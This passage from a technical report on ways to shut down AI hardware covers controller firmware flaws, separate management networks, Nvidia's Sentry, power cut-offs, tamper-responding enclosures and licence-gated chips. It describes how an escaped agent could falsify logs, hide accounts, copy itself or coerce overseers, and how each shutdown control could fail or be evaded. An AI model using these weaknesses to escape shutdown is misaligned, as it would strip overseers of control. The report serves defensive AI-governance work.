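An attacker who controls the management controller has the same power over the server, and security software on the host cannot detect their activity. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach a controller over the network could take it over without a valid login. They could then install malware, damage the firmware so that the server no longer started, or keep restarting the server. AMI released a fix that month. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known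 to have used. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. The attack needs only network access and software, so operators cannot assume that only authorised staff control the power.

Attackers may also reach the controller from the host. In January 2019, researchers disclosed that a widely used family of controller chips, as configured in many servers, let software on the host read and change the controller's memory. In Case A, an intruder could use such a flaw to spread from the hosts to the controllers. Even without a flaw, many servers let an administrator on the host create controller accounts or change the controller's settings, because this makes new machines easier to set up. Operators can usually restrict this access once the server is in service.

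Malware in a management controller can also deceive staff. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, which infected management controllers in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It blocked firmware updates while showing administrators that the updates had succeeded. Similar malware could presumably report that a server had powered off while it was still running.

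### A separate management network

The US National Security Agency and CISA advised organisations in June 2023 to put management controllers on an isolated part of the network, replace default passwords and install firmware updates. CISA also ordered federal civilian agencies to take management interfaces off the public internet or place them behind separate access controls. An attacker on the office network would then have to break into another system before exploiting a flaw like the one in MegaRAC.

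Dedicated cables and switches isolate management traffic from other traffic most strongly. Many operators instead run management traffic as a virtual network over shared equipment. This costs less, but a fault or an intruder in the shared switches can affect both kinds of traffic. Some servers also let the management controller share the host's network port. A separate port is better for shutdown because the command does not have to pass through a network card that the host also uses.

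Separate cables may not be enough if both networks depend on the same login service. An intruder who takes over that service could lock staff out of the controllers. Staff need a few emergency accounts that work without it, with the passwords kept in a safe.

Access controls can slow down a company's own engineers, as happened at Facebook on 4 October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centres. The company said its separate management network also failed, so it sent engineers to the sites. Physical security delayed them, and the equipment was hard to modify even on site. The outage lasted about six hours, although nobody was attacking Facebook. A similar delay in shutting down an escaped AI agent could be far too long. Regular drills are the obvious way to find such delays beforehand.

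### Nvidia's Sentry

Nvidia launched Sentry, software for monitoring and stopping AI agents from outside the host, in September 2026. It runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). Nvidia defines a DPU as a programmable processor that takes over networking, security and storage work from a server's main processor. In its launch post, Nvidia (2026) cited reports from AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments and that some had misreported what they did.

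The design runs AI models on Vera Rubin systems, agents and their tools on Vera processors, and Sentry on BlueField-4, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). An agent works by repeatedly sending requests to a model and acting on the replies. BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to the model, so Sentry can cut off that exchange.

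According to Nvidia (2026), a gateway in Sentry inspects traffic in both directions, and another part examines the memory in which the agent runs. Sentry therefore does not rely on the agent or the host's software to report accurately what the agent is doing. Business Today reports that Sentry can also control access to data, tools and outside services. If an agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block individual requests or cut off the agent's communications, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes.

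Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of this. The speed matters only if Sentry detects the problem. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can do so reliably, since that depends on the operator's rules and on how well the monitoring identifies bad behaviour. A connection to a forbidden address is easy to detect, but an agent that misuses a database it has permission to read may not break any rule.

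Quarantining an agent does not switch off an accelerator. The agent's program runs on a Vera processor, while the model runs on Rubin accelerators, which stay powered and can keep serving other agents. A training run may involve no agent, and its accelerators mostly exchange results over a dedicated high-speed network, which normally uses other network chips in Nvidia's data-centre designs. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net, not a universal off switch.

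Sentry could still support a shutdown. If an AI system had taken over a host, a DPU outside the system's control could cut the host's connections while staff turned off the power. But Sentry needs supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026), so an operator cannot install it on older servers that lack this hardware. The operator also writes the rules, so Sentry constrains agents but not the operator.

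### Where to put the power switch

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one for emergency power shutoff, PE-10. According to Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, an organisation must be able to cut power to a system or individual components in an emergency, put the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and protect them from unauthorised use. The organisation chooses the components and the switch locations. NIST includes the control in its baselines for systems where a security failure would have a moderate or high impact.

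PE-10 protects against someone who cuts the power without permission, but its text does not mention someone who wires around the switch to keep the power on. NIST's next control, PE-11, calls for backup power that lets staff shut a system down in an orderly way or move it to a longer-lasting supply. The two controls are compatible only if the emergency switch also cuts off backup power. If the switch is between the grid and the batteries, the servers keep running, as they would in an ordinary power cut. The switch has to be between the backup supply and the racks, or also disconnect the batteries and stop the generators.

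Servers usually have at least two power supplies on separate feeds, so that one can fail without stopping the machine. A cut-off has to disconnect every feed. If each rack held four servers, the example run would fill 32 racks and have 64 feeds. A larger breaker could cut many feeds at once, but it might also stop other customers' servers.

The control wires of an independently wired cut-off do not pass through the data-centre network or a management controller, so an intruder who has taken over both still cannot disable it remotely. The effect of cutting these wires depends on the type of breaker. A breaker with a shunt trip needs a current to open, so cutting the wire prevents the shutdown. A breaker with an undervoltage release is fail-closed, because it opens and cuts the power when its control current stops.

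Operators can also buy power strips whose outlets staff can switch over the network. These are useful if a management controller does not respond, but they are small computers with their own flaws. In August 2023 the security company Trellix reported vulnerabilities in power-management products from CyberPower and Dataprobe that could let a remote attacker cut the power to a data centre's equipment. An attacker with that control could also turn an outlet back on after staff had switched it off. Electricians padlock breakers in the off position to keep the power off during repairs, and the same padlock would keep a server off after a shutdown.

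### Cutting the power from outside

If the people inside will not use these switches, the government might try to disconnect the site from the grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that US officials could not do this both quickly and legally today. The paper places disconnection last among six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control, because it is the least precise and most costly.

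| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
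| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and colocation companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

In the main example, which does not involve a superintelligence, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates accounts that nobody has fully listed. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer controls neither the adapted model nor the hardware, so it cannot stop the agent.

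Shutdown methods may also fail together. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. Multiplying the methods' chances of failure as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so officials would have to consider more sites, which would be smaller and harder to spot. The researchers also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a cut-off. A grid cut-off is most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on known hardware and cannot move quickly.

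Even then, backup power is a serious obstacle. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Data centres can also switch to it automatically. In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused a series of voltage dips, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts moved to backup power almost at once, as their equipment was designed to do. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, found that many of them stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

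Colgan and colleagues consider the courts a more realistic route when a company will not act voluntarily, although a court order takes time to obtain. They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism seems fair for a power shutdown, because a law can name the official who gives the order even if nobody has checked which breaker is downstream of the batteries.

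### The two cases

In Case A, the staff first force the power off through the management controllers, over a network that the hosts cannot reach. If the power meters show that some servers are still running, they open the rack feeds by hand. At one minute per rack, one person would need about half an hour for all 32. If that is too slow, they can open the breaker for the hall, which would also stop other work.

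The meters are much less useful for deciding whether to order a shutdown. A hijacked training run may draw the same power as a legitimate one, and an intruder who falsifies the logs, like the agent in the Brown example, may persuade the staff that nothing is wrong. Monitoring from a separate processor, which Sentry does for agents, could help if it works as Nvidia claims.

Before restoring power, staff have to check the management controllers as well as the hosts. An altered controller could give the intruder control of a server again, even after the server has been reinstalled. Staff should keep the breakers padlocked until they have finished checking, because an automatic restart setting could otherwise start an unchecked server.

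In Case B, the access controls protect the operator, whose managers decide who can open the racks, log in to the controllers and change Sentry's rules. The managers can also bypass an emergency switch or post a guard beside it. Wiring the switch independently does not help when an operator that wants to keep the machines running owns the equipment at both ends.

If the operator is a company in a country with working courts, police with a court order could enter the site, open the breakers downstream of the generators and stop all 128 servers within minutes. If a state has seized the site, it also controls the police, so outsiders can only cut off the site's electricity and fuel, which is slow.

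## Tamper evidence and tamper response

The operator in Case B can open every rack and server in the building, so protection against that operator has to be on the accelerators or sealed around them, and it has to work without a guard.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes interference too expensive for some attackers. Tamper evidence lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered. Tamper response reacts to interference, for example by deleting keys. A thick steel case provides resistance, a numbered seal across its lid provides evidence, and a switch under the lid that wipes a key provides a response. They call a device "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker can defeat it, so a case that is tamper-proof against a smuggler may not be against a state.

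### The levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. It defines four levels of physical security, and each adds requirements to the one below.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
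| 3 | A strong enclosure, with secrets wiped when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate wiping, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

An attacker may avoid the door switch on a Level 3 module by drilling through the enclosure wall, but a Level 4 module must also detect the drilling.

The standard exists to keep keys secret, so a module can meet Level 4 by wiping its secrets and does not have to stop computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest similar standards for AI hardware, with additions for high-performance chips. To enforce a shutdown, such a standard would also have to require the chip to stop computing.

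### How an enclosure senses an intrusion

IBM's 4765, a plug-in card that protects keys for banks and other organisations, reached Level 4 under the previous version of the standard. A flexible, resin-covered sheet of fine conducting lines surrounds the protected circuits. A circuit inside monitors the lines continuously. If a drill or probe breaks a line or connects two, the electrical readings change, and the card erases its keys and becomes permanently unusable. The card also has temperature and radiation sensors, because extreme cold or X-rays can make memory keep its contents after an attempt to erase them.

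Batteries on the card power the sensors when the server is off. Without them, an attacker could unplug the card and drill into it undetected. The card therefore also erases its keys if it loses both battery and mains power, so an owner who lets the batteries run down can lose the use of the card.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but the makers publish little about the defences, and Petrie and Aarne don't know how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure also doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside it. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from an older IBM module through its ordinary software commands, without opening it.

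According to *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018), manufacturers relied on battery-backed monitoring for decades. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* describes batteries and special manufacturing equipment as obstacles to wider use. Batteries add weight, and the device is awkward to ship because it must never lose power.

In 2018, researchers in Germany presented B-TREPID, an envelope that needs no battery because the device derives a key from the envelope itself. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a sheet of 18.5 by 9 centimetres that wraps around the circuit board's casing. The sheet has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with insulation between them. Electrodes from the two layers can hold a small electric charge where they cross, and how much they can hold varies slightly between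 envelopes because of manufacturing differences. Engineers call an object with such measurable, hard-to-copy variations a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

When the device starts, it checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances and calculates a key from them, which it uses to decrypt its firmware. In a simplified example, three crossings measure 203, 118 and 161. The device rounds them to 200, 120 and 160 and hashes the result to get the key. On a warm day the readings may be 201, 121 and 163, which round to the same numbers and give the same key. If someone drills through the second crossing and its reading falls to 84, the device calculates a different key and cannot decrypt the firmware. Real designs use more elaborate methods to correct for small changes.

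*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) points out that the owner can therefore switch the device off completely. No sensor detects drilling while the power is off, but the damage prevents the device from starting again. A running device already has the key, so it also needs active sensors. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving a key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. They also warn that an attacker might read the key from the device's internal wiring while it is in use, unless the designer places the wiring where nobody can reach it without first destroying the enclosure's readings.

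### When wiping a key stops a chip

The IBM card is useless without its keys because its function is to use them, but an accelerator does arithmetic, which does not need a key.

When someone opens the enclosure around an accelerator, the enclosure can wipe a key, and the effect depends on which key it wipes. If it wipes only the key that signs attestation reports, the accelerator can no longer prove what firmware it started, but it can still train a model. If it wipes the key to the model weights, the operator can load another copy of the weights. If it wipes the key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware, the accelerator cannot start again, but firmware that is already running no longer needs the key, so the enclosure also has to reset the accelerator or cut its power.

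Even encrypted firmware may not be enough. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtains one unencrypted copy can use it on every chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak one. Secure boot would probably accept the copy, since the manufacturer signed it. The manufacturer could instead encrypt the settings that tune each chip's circuits, but an attacker who learned the tuning procedure could work out those settings again.

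Permanent damage avoids this problem. A manufacturer can build thousands or millions of one-way fuses into a chip and design it to work only while they are in a particular state. The enclosure changes that state when it detects an intrusion. Because the fuses have to be part of the chip's design, nobody can add them to existing accelerators. A voltage surge from charged capacitors could also destroy critical parts. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit existing hardware better because it does not require changes to the main chip.

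Sencan (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, tested using small explosive charges to destroy an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. The talk described the method as reliable when the charge was well placed, but three of the eight arrangements failed or gave an unclear result. The tests did not include a sensor to detect tampering and set off the charge. The method would also need permits, trained staff and a container safe enough for an ordinary data centre, which Sencan left to future work.

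### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Most research on tamper protection concerns small devices such as smart cards, according to O'Gara and colleagues. AI accelerators produce much more heat. One Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

Petrie and Aarne consider putting the sensing layer between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the enclosure could surround both the chip and the cooler. Air would then have to pass through the enclosure wall, perhaps through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

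The need for repairs is a reason to use small enclosures. It is safest never to reopen an enclosure, but a larger one is more likely to contain a part that fails. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, an enclosure holding eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure a year. With 72 accelerators, the number in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the chance would be more than 97%. Manufacturers could include spare accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne think would be easier in the NVL72 than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around each chip, but an attacker who defeats one reaches every accelerator inside.

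False alarms are a serious problem for any response that destroys hardware. Suppose each of the 1,024 accelerators in the example run has an enclosure that raises a false alarm once in 100 years on average. The operator would lose about ten accelerators a year. At $30,000 each, that is roughly $300,000, or 1% of the purchase price of all 1,024. A cluster of 100,000 would have nearly three false alarms a day, and each could interrupt training. The interruptions might be a bigger problem for the operator than the price of the lost chips.

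Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several sensors to agree, as refineries do. But if two sensors out of three have to agree, an attacker can prevent the response by disabling two. Petrie and Aarne prefer many sensors that can each trigger the response on their own, which is harder to defeat but gives more chances for a false alarm. A compromise would be to destroy the chip only after an unmistakable sign of tampering, such as a cut mesh, and to respond to doubtful readings with a halt that the manufacturer can lift after an inspection.

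### Connections between protected parts

An accelerator needs power and data, so cables have to pass through the enclosure wall. Someone who cannot open the enclosure can still read or change the traffic on them. Encryption prevents this, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting traffic between the H100 and its own memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the same enclosure.

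*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable models, calls for accelerators that keep a model safe even if someone has taken over the host, tapped the connections or physically attacked the hardware. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. Like other protection against theft, this would not make the accelerator stop running.

Attackers may also take components apart and reassemble them in a different arrangement. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that components check one another's identifiers and refuse to work with a replacement. This could prevent an attacker from moving an accelerator to a board that lacks the part that shuts it down, provided the check is inside the accelerator.

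### The FlexHEG enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) combine an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks how an AI chip is being used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, describes the idea. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions that pass through. It can report on the chip's work and, if the firmware includes rules for this, block work that is prohibited or lacks a current licence. The enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, so an attacker has to open it to cut the connection between them.

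If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. Blowing fuses to disable the AI chip permanently is optional. Unless the fuses are blown or the AI chip cannot run without a firmware key, an attacker might be able to use the opened chip without the guarantee processor.

The circuits that detect tampering and respond to it are separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely. This prevents a saboteur from destroying thousands of chips over the network. It also means an authority could not use the tamper response as a shutdown command.

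Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect that early versions may be less secure. They think very strong physical protection could take several years to achieve. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, although they cannot estimate the cost per device.

The timetable is also difficult. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for major data-centre construction. But they estimate that new accelerators with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development. They are therefore interested in retrofitting existing machines. The first systems might rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors, with a makeshift response that wipes the memory and start-up code.

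Few tests have been published. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power use. They also describe a radio-based sensor for enclosures, but its published detection tests used only metal probes. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined a sensing enclosure with a working AI accelerator and a response that disabled the accelerator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems.

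### Seals and inspections

Tamper evidence is easier to build than tamper response because it probably needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip. CNAS considers it a promising next step for AI chips and thinks it could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Data centres already have cameras, and Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock video that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. People have reportedly learned to defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating thousands of seals under working cameras would be much harder.

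The threat of discovery may deter a company or state that wants to appear compliant, and Ansari bases his proposed treaty standard on this effect. He rates physical inspection as possible with today's technology, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the operator has altered 1% of them. A chip chosen at random has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that 300 random checks find at least one altered chip is

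1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The true figure is slightly higher because inspectors would not check the same chip twice. A site with 100,000 chips would need about the same number of checks if 1% of them were altered.

The result depends on inspectors recognising altered chips. If they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, the chance of finding any would fall to 78%, and if they recognised one in ten, it would fall to 26%. A broken seal may be obvious, but a small change to the circuits inside a chip may be visible only after a laboratory has cut the chip open. Inspectors also need a complete list of the chips and have to choose the sample themselves, or the operator could keep altered chips out of it.

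Sampling is likely to miss a small number of altered chips. If the operator had altered only the eight accelerators in one server, inspectors who checked 300 of 10,000 chips would have about a 22% chance of finding any of them. They would have to check roughly 3,100 to reach 95%. This matters most for a model that is already trained, because one server may be enough to run it.

Inspectors also discover tampering only after it has happened. If an operator disables a shutdown feature in January and inspectors find the broken seal in April, the chips may have run for three months. The broken seal can lead to penalties or a raid, but it does not stop the computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators could regularly send a message confirming that their enclosures are intact, so that staff could investigate any that stopped doing so. This would shorten the delay, but someone would still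 have to go to the machine and stop it.

### The two cases

In Case A, the hostile software does not need to open an enclosure. It can give the accelerators work through their normal connections, which neither a seal nor a mesh would detect. The staff should still be able to cut the main power, because an enclosure's battery needs to power only its sensors. Seals can later help the staff check whether an accomplice attached a device to a server.

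The enclosures could make Case A worse if software could trigger the tamper response, because the intruder could then threaten to destroy all 1,024 accelerators. Keeping the response separate from the software, as FlexHEG does, removes that threat. Staff must also be able to reach the power cables and breakers while the enclosures are locked.

In Case B, the operator can turn inspectors away, and evidence of tampering adds little once the operator has openly refused the order. Tamper response is more useful because it works without anyone's cooperation, but it helps only if the operator has a reason to open the enclosure. Today's accelerators are fail-open, so the operator could leave every enclosure intact and continue computing.

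That changes if the enclosure contains a mechanism that stops the accelerator unless it receives fresh permission. The operator then has to defeat the enclosure before the current permission runs out, and a mistake can destroy the accelerator. But an operator with 1,024 accelerators could ruin 50 while learning to open the enclosures safely and still have 974.

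## Chips that stop when permission expires

Researchers have built and tested a mechanism that stops small internet-connected devices when their permission runs out, but have published only designs of such mechanisms for AI chips.

### A watchdog timer that needs a signature

Many devices contain a watchdog timer, which restarts the device unless its software keeps resetting the timer. This helps when software freezes, but an attacker who controls the software can reset the timer too. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, therefore designed an authenticated watchdog timer, which accepts an extension only if it carries the signature of the owner's server. It works as follows:

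1. When the device starts, its boot code gives the timer a period, such as one day, and the server's public key. Nobody can change either until the next restart.
2. Software on the device gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the server with a signed report of the device's firmware.
3. If the server approves the firmware, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of seconds.
4. The timer checks the ticket and extends its deadline by that many seconds.
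5. If the deadline passes, the timer restarts the device.

A restart alone would not remove an attacker who had altered the firmware, so the boot code starts the firmware only if the server has approved it. Otherwise, it fetches a replacement. A device that cannot reach the server can wait or start in a limited safe mode. In this mode, a lift, for example, could keep carrying passengers with its network connection switched off.

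Xu and colleagues built prototypes on three small computers costing about $15 to $240. The timer ran on a separate board, whose processor cost less than $3 in bulk. In tests lasting up to a day, the devices' usual software worked normally. Programs ran 0.28% to 0.64% slower on average with a one-minute timer, and at most 0.16% slower with a five-minute timer. Starting up took 0.3 to 4.3 seconds longer if the device had obtained approval in advance, and 5 to 18 seconds longer if it had to contact the server first.

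These results apply to an attacker who works only through software. Xu and colleagues exclude physical access and assume that nobody can block the network forever. Their separate timer acts through one reset wire, which someone with physical access could cut. They also built a version that runs in a protected area of the main processor, as does *Lazarus*, a later system described in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*. This design has no exposed reset wire, but it depends on the processor keeping the attacker's software out of the protected area.

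The prototypes were not AI servers, which Xu and colleagues thought management controllers could recover effectively. A signed timer could still be a useful backup if an intruder took over the controller. It would have to cut the server's main power, since a restart might relaunch the job.

### A licence in the firmware

In January 2024, CNAS and RAND each described offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it has a signed licence from a regulator. Petrie then designed a minimal version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update. After secure boot, the chip would do the following:

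1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, grant a sensible amount of use and carry the regulator's signature. Its serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing until someone supplies one.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the granted amount to its allowance.
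4. The chip reduces the allowance as its clock ticks. At zero, it halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 clock cycles. The licence would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU.

Besides secure boot with rollback protection, the chip needs a unique identity and some permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's H100 seems to have these features, but Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses any unused allowance when the power goes off.

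Petrie suggests an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it would send the regulator a request containing a random number, and the regulator would sign it. The chip would not need a permanent record of old licences, but someone would have to get a message to the regulator and back after every restart.

He acknowledged that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, but expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. To make the meter harder to tamper with, the chip could compare several clocks and cancel the rest of its licence if their readings differed.

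In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. But in an April 2026 review of the field, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

### Other places to check the licence

CNAS would put the check in a dedicated security processor on the chip, which should be harder to tamper with than ordinary firmware. The RAND proposal would slow a GPU with an expired licence to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. Together, the 1,024 accelerators in the example run would do about as much work as ten at normal speed. That would cripple the training run and leave enough capacity for staff to diagnose a fault, but a finished model might still answer requests, though slowly.

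According to Ansari, the RAND researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a server processor. Intel's product shows that companies can sell chips with signed restrictions, but its customers have far less reason to attack those restrictions than an operator about to lose an entire data centre.

A FlexHEG guarantee processor could also check the licence. Ansari considers a single processor easier to protect than many small circuits spread across a chip, although an attacker who defeated it would defeat the whole mechanism. Nobody has published how much routing all the chip's traffic through the processor would slow the chip down.

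### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the chip so that there is no single point of failure. Each block is a small circuit that controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If a block stops, the chip's calculations come out wrong.

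Each block generates its own random 128-bit nonce. A microcontroller on the chip can collect the nonces and pass them, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce. When a block receives its licence, it checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

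Petrie bases the size of a block on a published signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker could reuse an old licence if a block repeated the nonce it was issued for. Petrie puts the chance of a match at about 10^−25, assuming that the authoriser has issued 36 × 10^12 licences. But the factors he lists (1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years) multiply to only 3.65 × 10^12. His total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The smaller total lowers the chance to about 10^−26, so his conclusion that it is negligible still holds.

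Having many blocks helps most against attacks that must be repeated on each one. An attacker using an ion beam would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip, and Petrie notes that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit the smallest features of advanced chips. Briefly disturbing the power might make one block skip its check, but the attacker would have to make thousands skip theirs, and the designer could have the blocks run their checks at different, random times.

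Extra copies of a block do not help if they all share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. Some would use a different signature method, in case quantum computers break the usual one, and others would use no cryptography and rely on a long list of secret bits shared with the authoriser. The manufacturer would also have to check that no route through the chip bypasses the blocks, and outsiders would need to take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes.

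### How long a disconnected chip keeps running

Suppose a licence lets a chip run for a period *L*, and the operator renews it every *r*, which restores the full period each time. When someone cuts the chip off, the latest renewal may have happened a moment earlier or almost *r* earlier. The chip therefore keeps running for between

*L* − *r* and *L*.

If a licence lasts seven days and the operator renews it daily, a chip that receives no more licences runs for another six to seven days. An accidental network outage therefore never stops the chip if it lasts less than six days, and always does if it lasts more than seven.

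| Licence length *L* | Renewal interval *r* | Running time after a cut-off | Effect of a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | None |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | None |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes | Every chip stops |

Renewing more often makes the stopping time more predictable, but only a shorter licence makes the chips stop sooner. No choice of *L* and *r* both guarantees a stop within an hour and keeps the chips running through a six-hour outage.

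In the example run, the 1,024 accelerators might renew their licences at different times of day. The first licences would lapse about six days after a cut-off, and the training run would probably stall. If the servers were instead running separate copies of a finished model, the copies would stop one by one over the seventh day.

An operator who expects a dispute can save licences in advance. The licences in Petrie's firmware design carry no date, so four spare seven-day licences would keep a chip running for another 28 days. He suggests that regulators issue more licences only after receiving a signed report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

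With the security blocks, a licence is valid only for the current nonce, so an operator cannot collect several for later use. But each licence adds to the chip's remaining allowance. If the authoriser sent a seven-day licence every day, the allowance would grow by six days daily, and after a month the chip could run for about half a year without contact. The authoriser should replace only what the chip has used, or the designer should cap the allowance. The blocks also count operations instead of hours, so the allowance would last twice as long on a chip working at half speed, although the chip would do no more work.

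### Block size and signing keys

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to hide their secrets and detect deliberate faults, and Ansari thinks adding them would make the transistor budget tight. The signature checker alone uses 36,000 of the 40,000.

The main design avoids part of this problem because each block stores only a public key, so an attacker who measures its power use has no secret to find. It would still need protection against faults that an attacker causes deliberately, and the variants with secret keys would need protection against both attacks. But even if each block were ten times larger, 10,000 of them would take up 5% of an H100, and 1,000 would take up 0.5%. Ansari's objection may mean fewer blocks or a somewhat more expensive chip, without ruling out the approach.

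Theft of the signing keys is a more serious danger. Petrie wants to fix the public key permanently in the circuit so that nobody can misconfigure it, but then the manufacturer could not cancel a stolen key on chips it has already sold. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

Several authorities could also share control, with each licence needing signatures from at least *k* of *n* authorities. A thief would then need *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 authorities could stop the chips by refusing to sign. With nine authorities and a two-thirds rule, a thief would need six keys and four authorities could stop the chips. A saboteur who destroyed every copy of four keys could also disable the chips permanently. Raising the threshold to eight would make theft harder, but losing two keys would then stop the chips.

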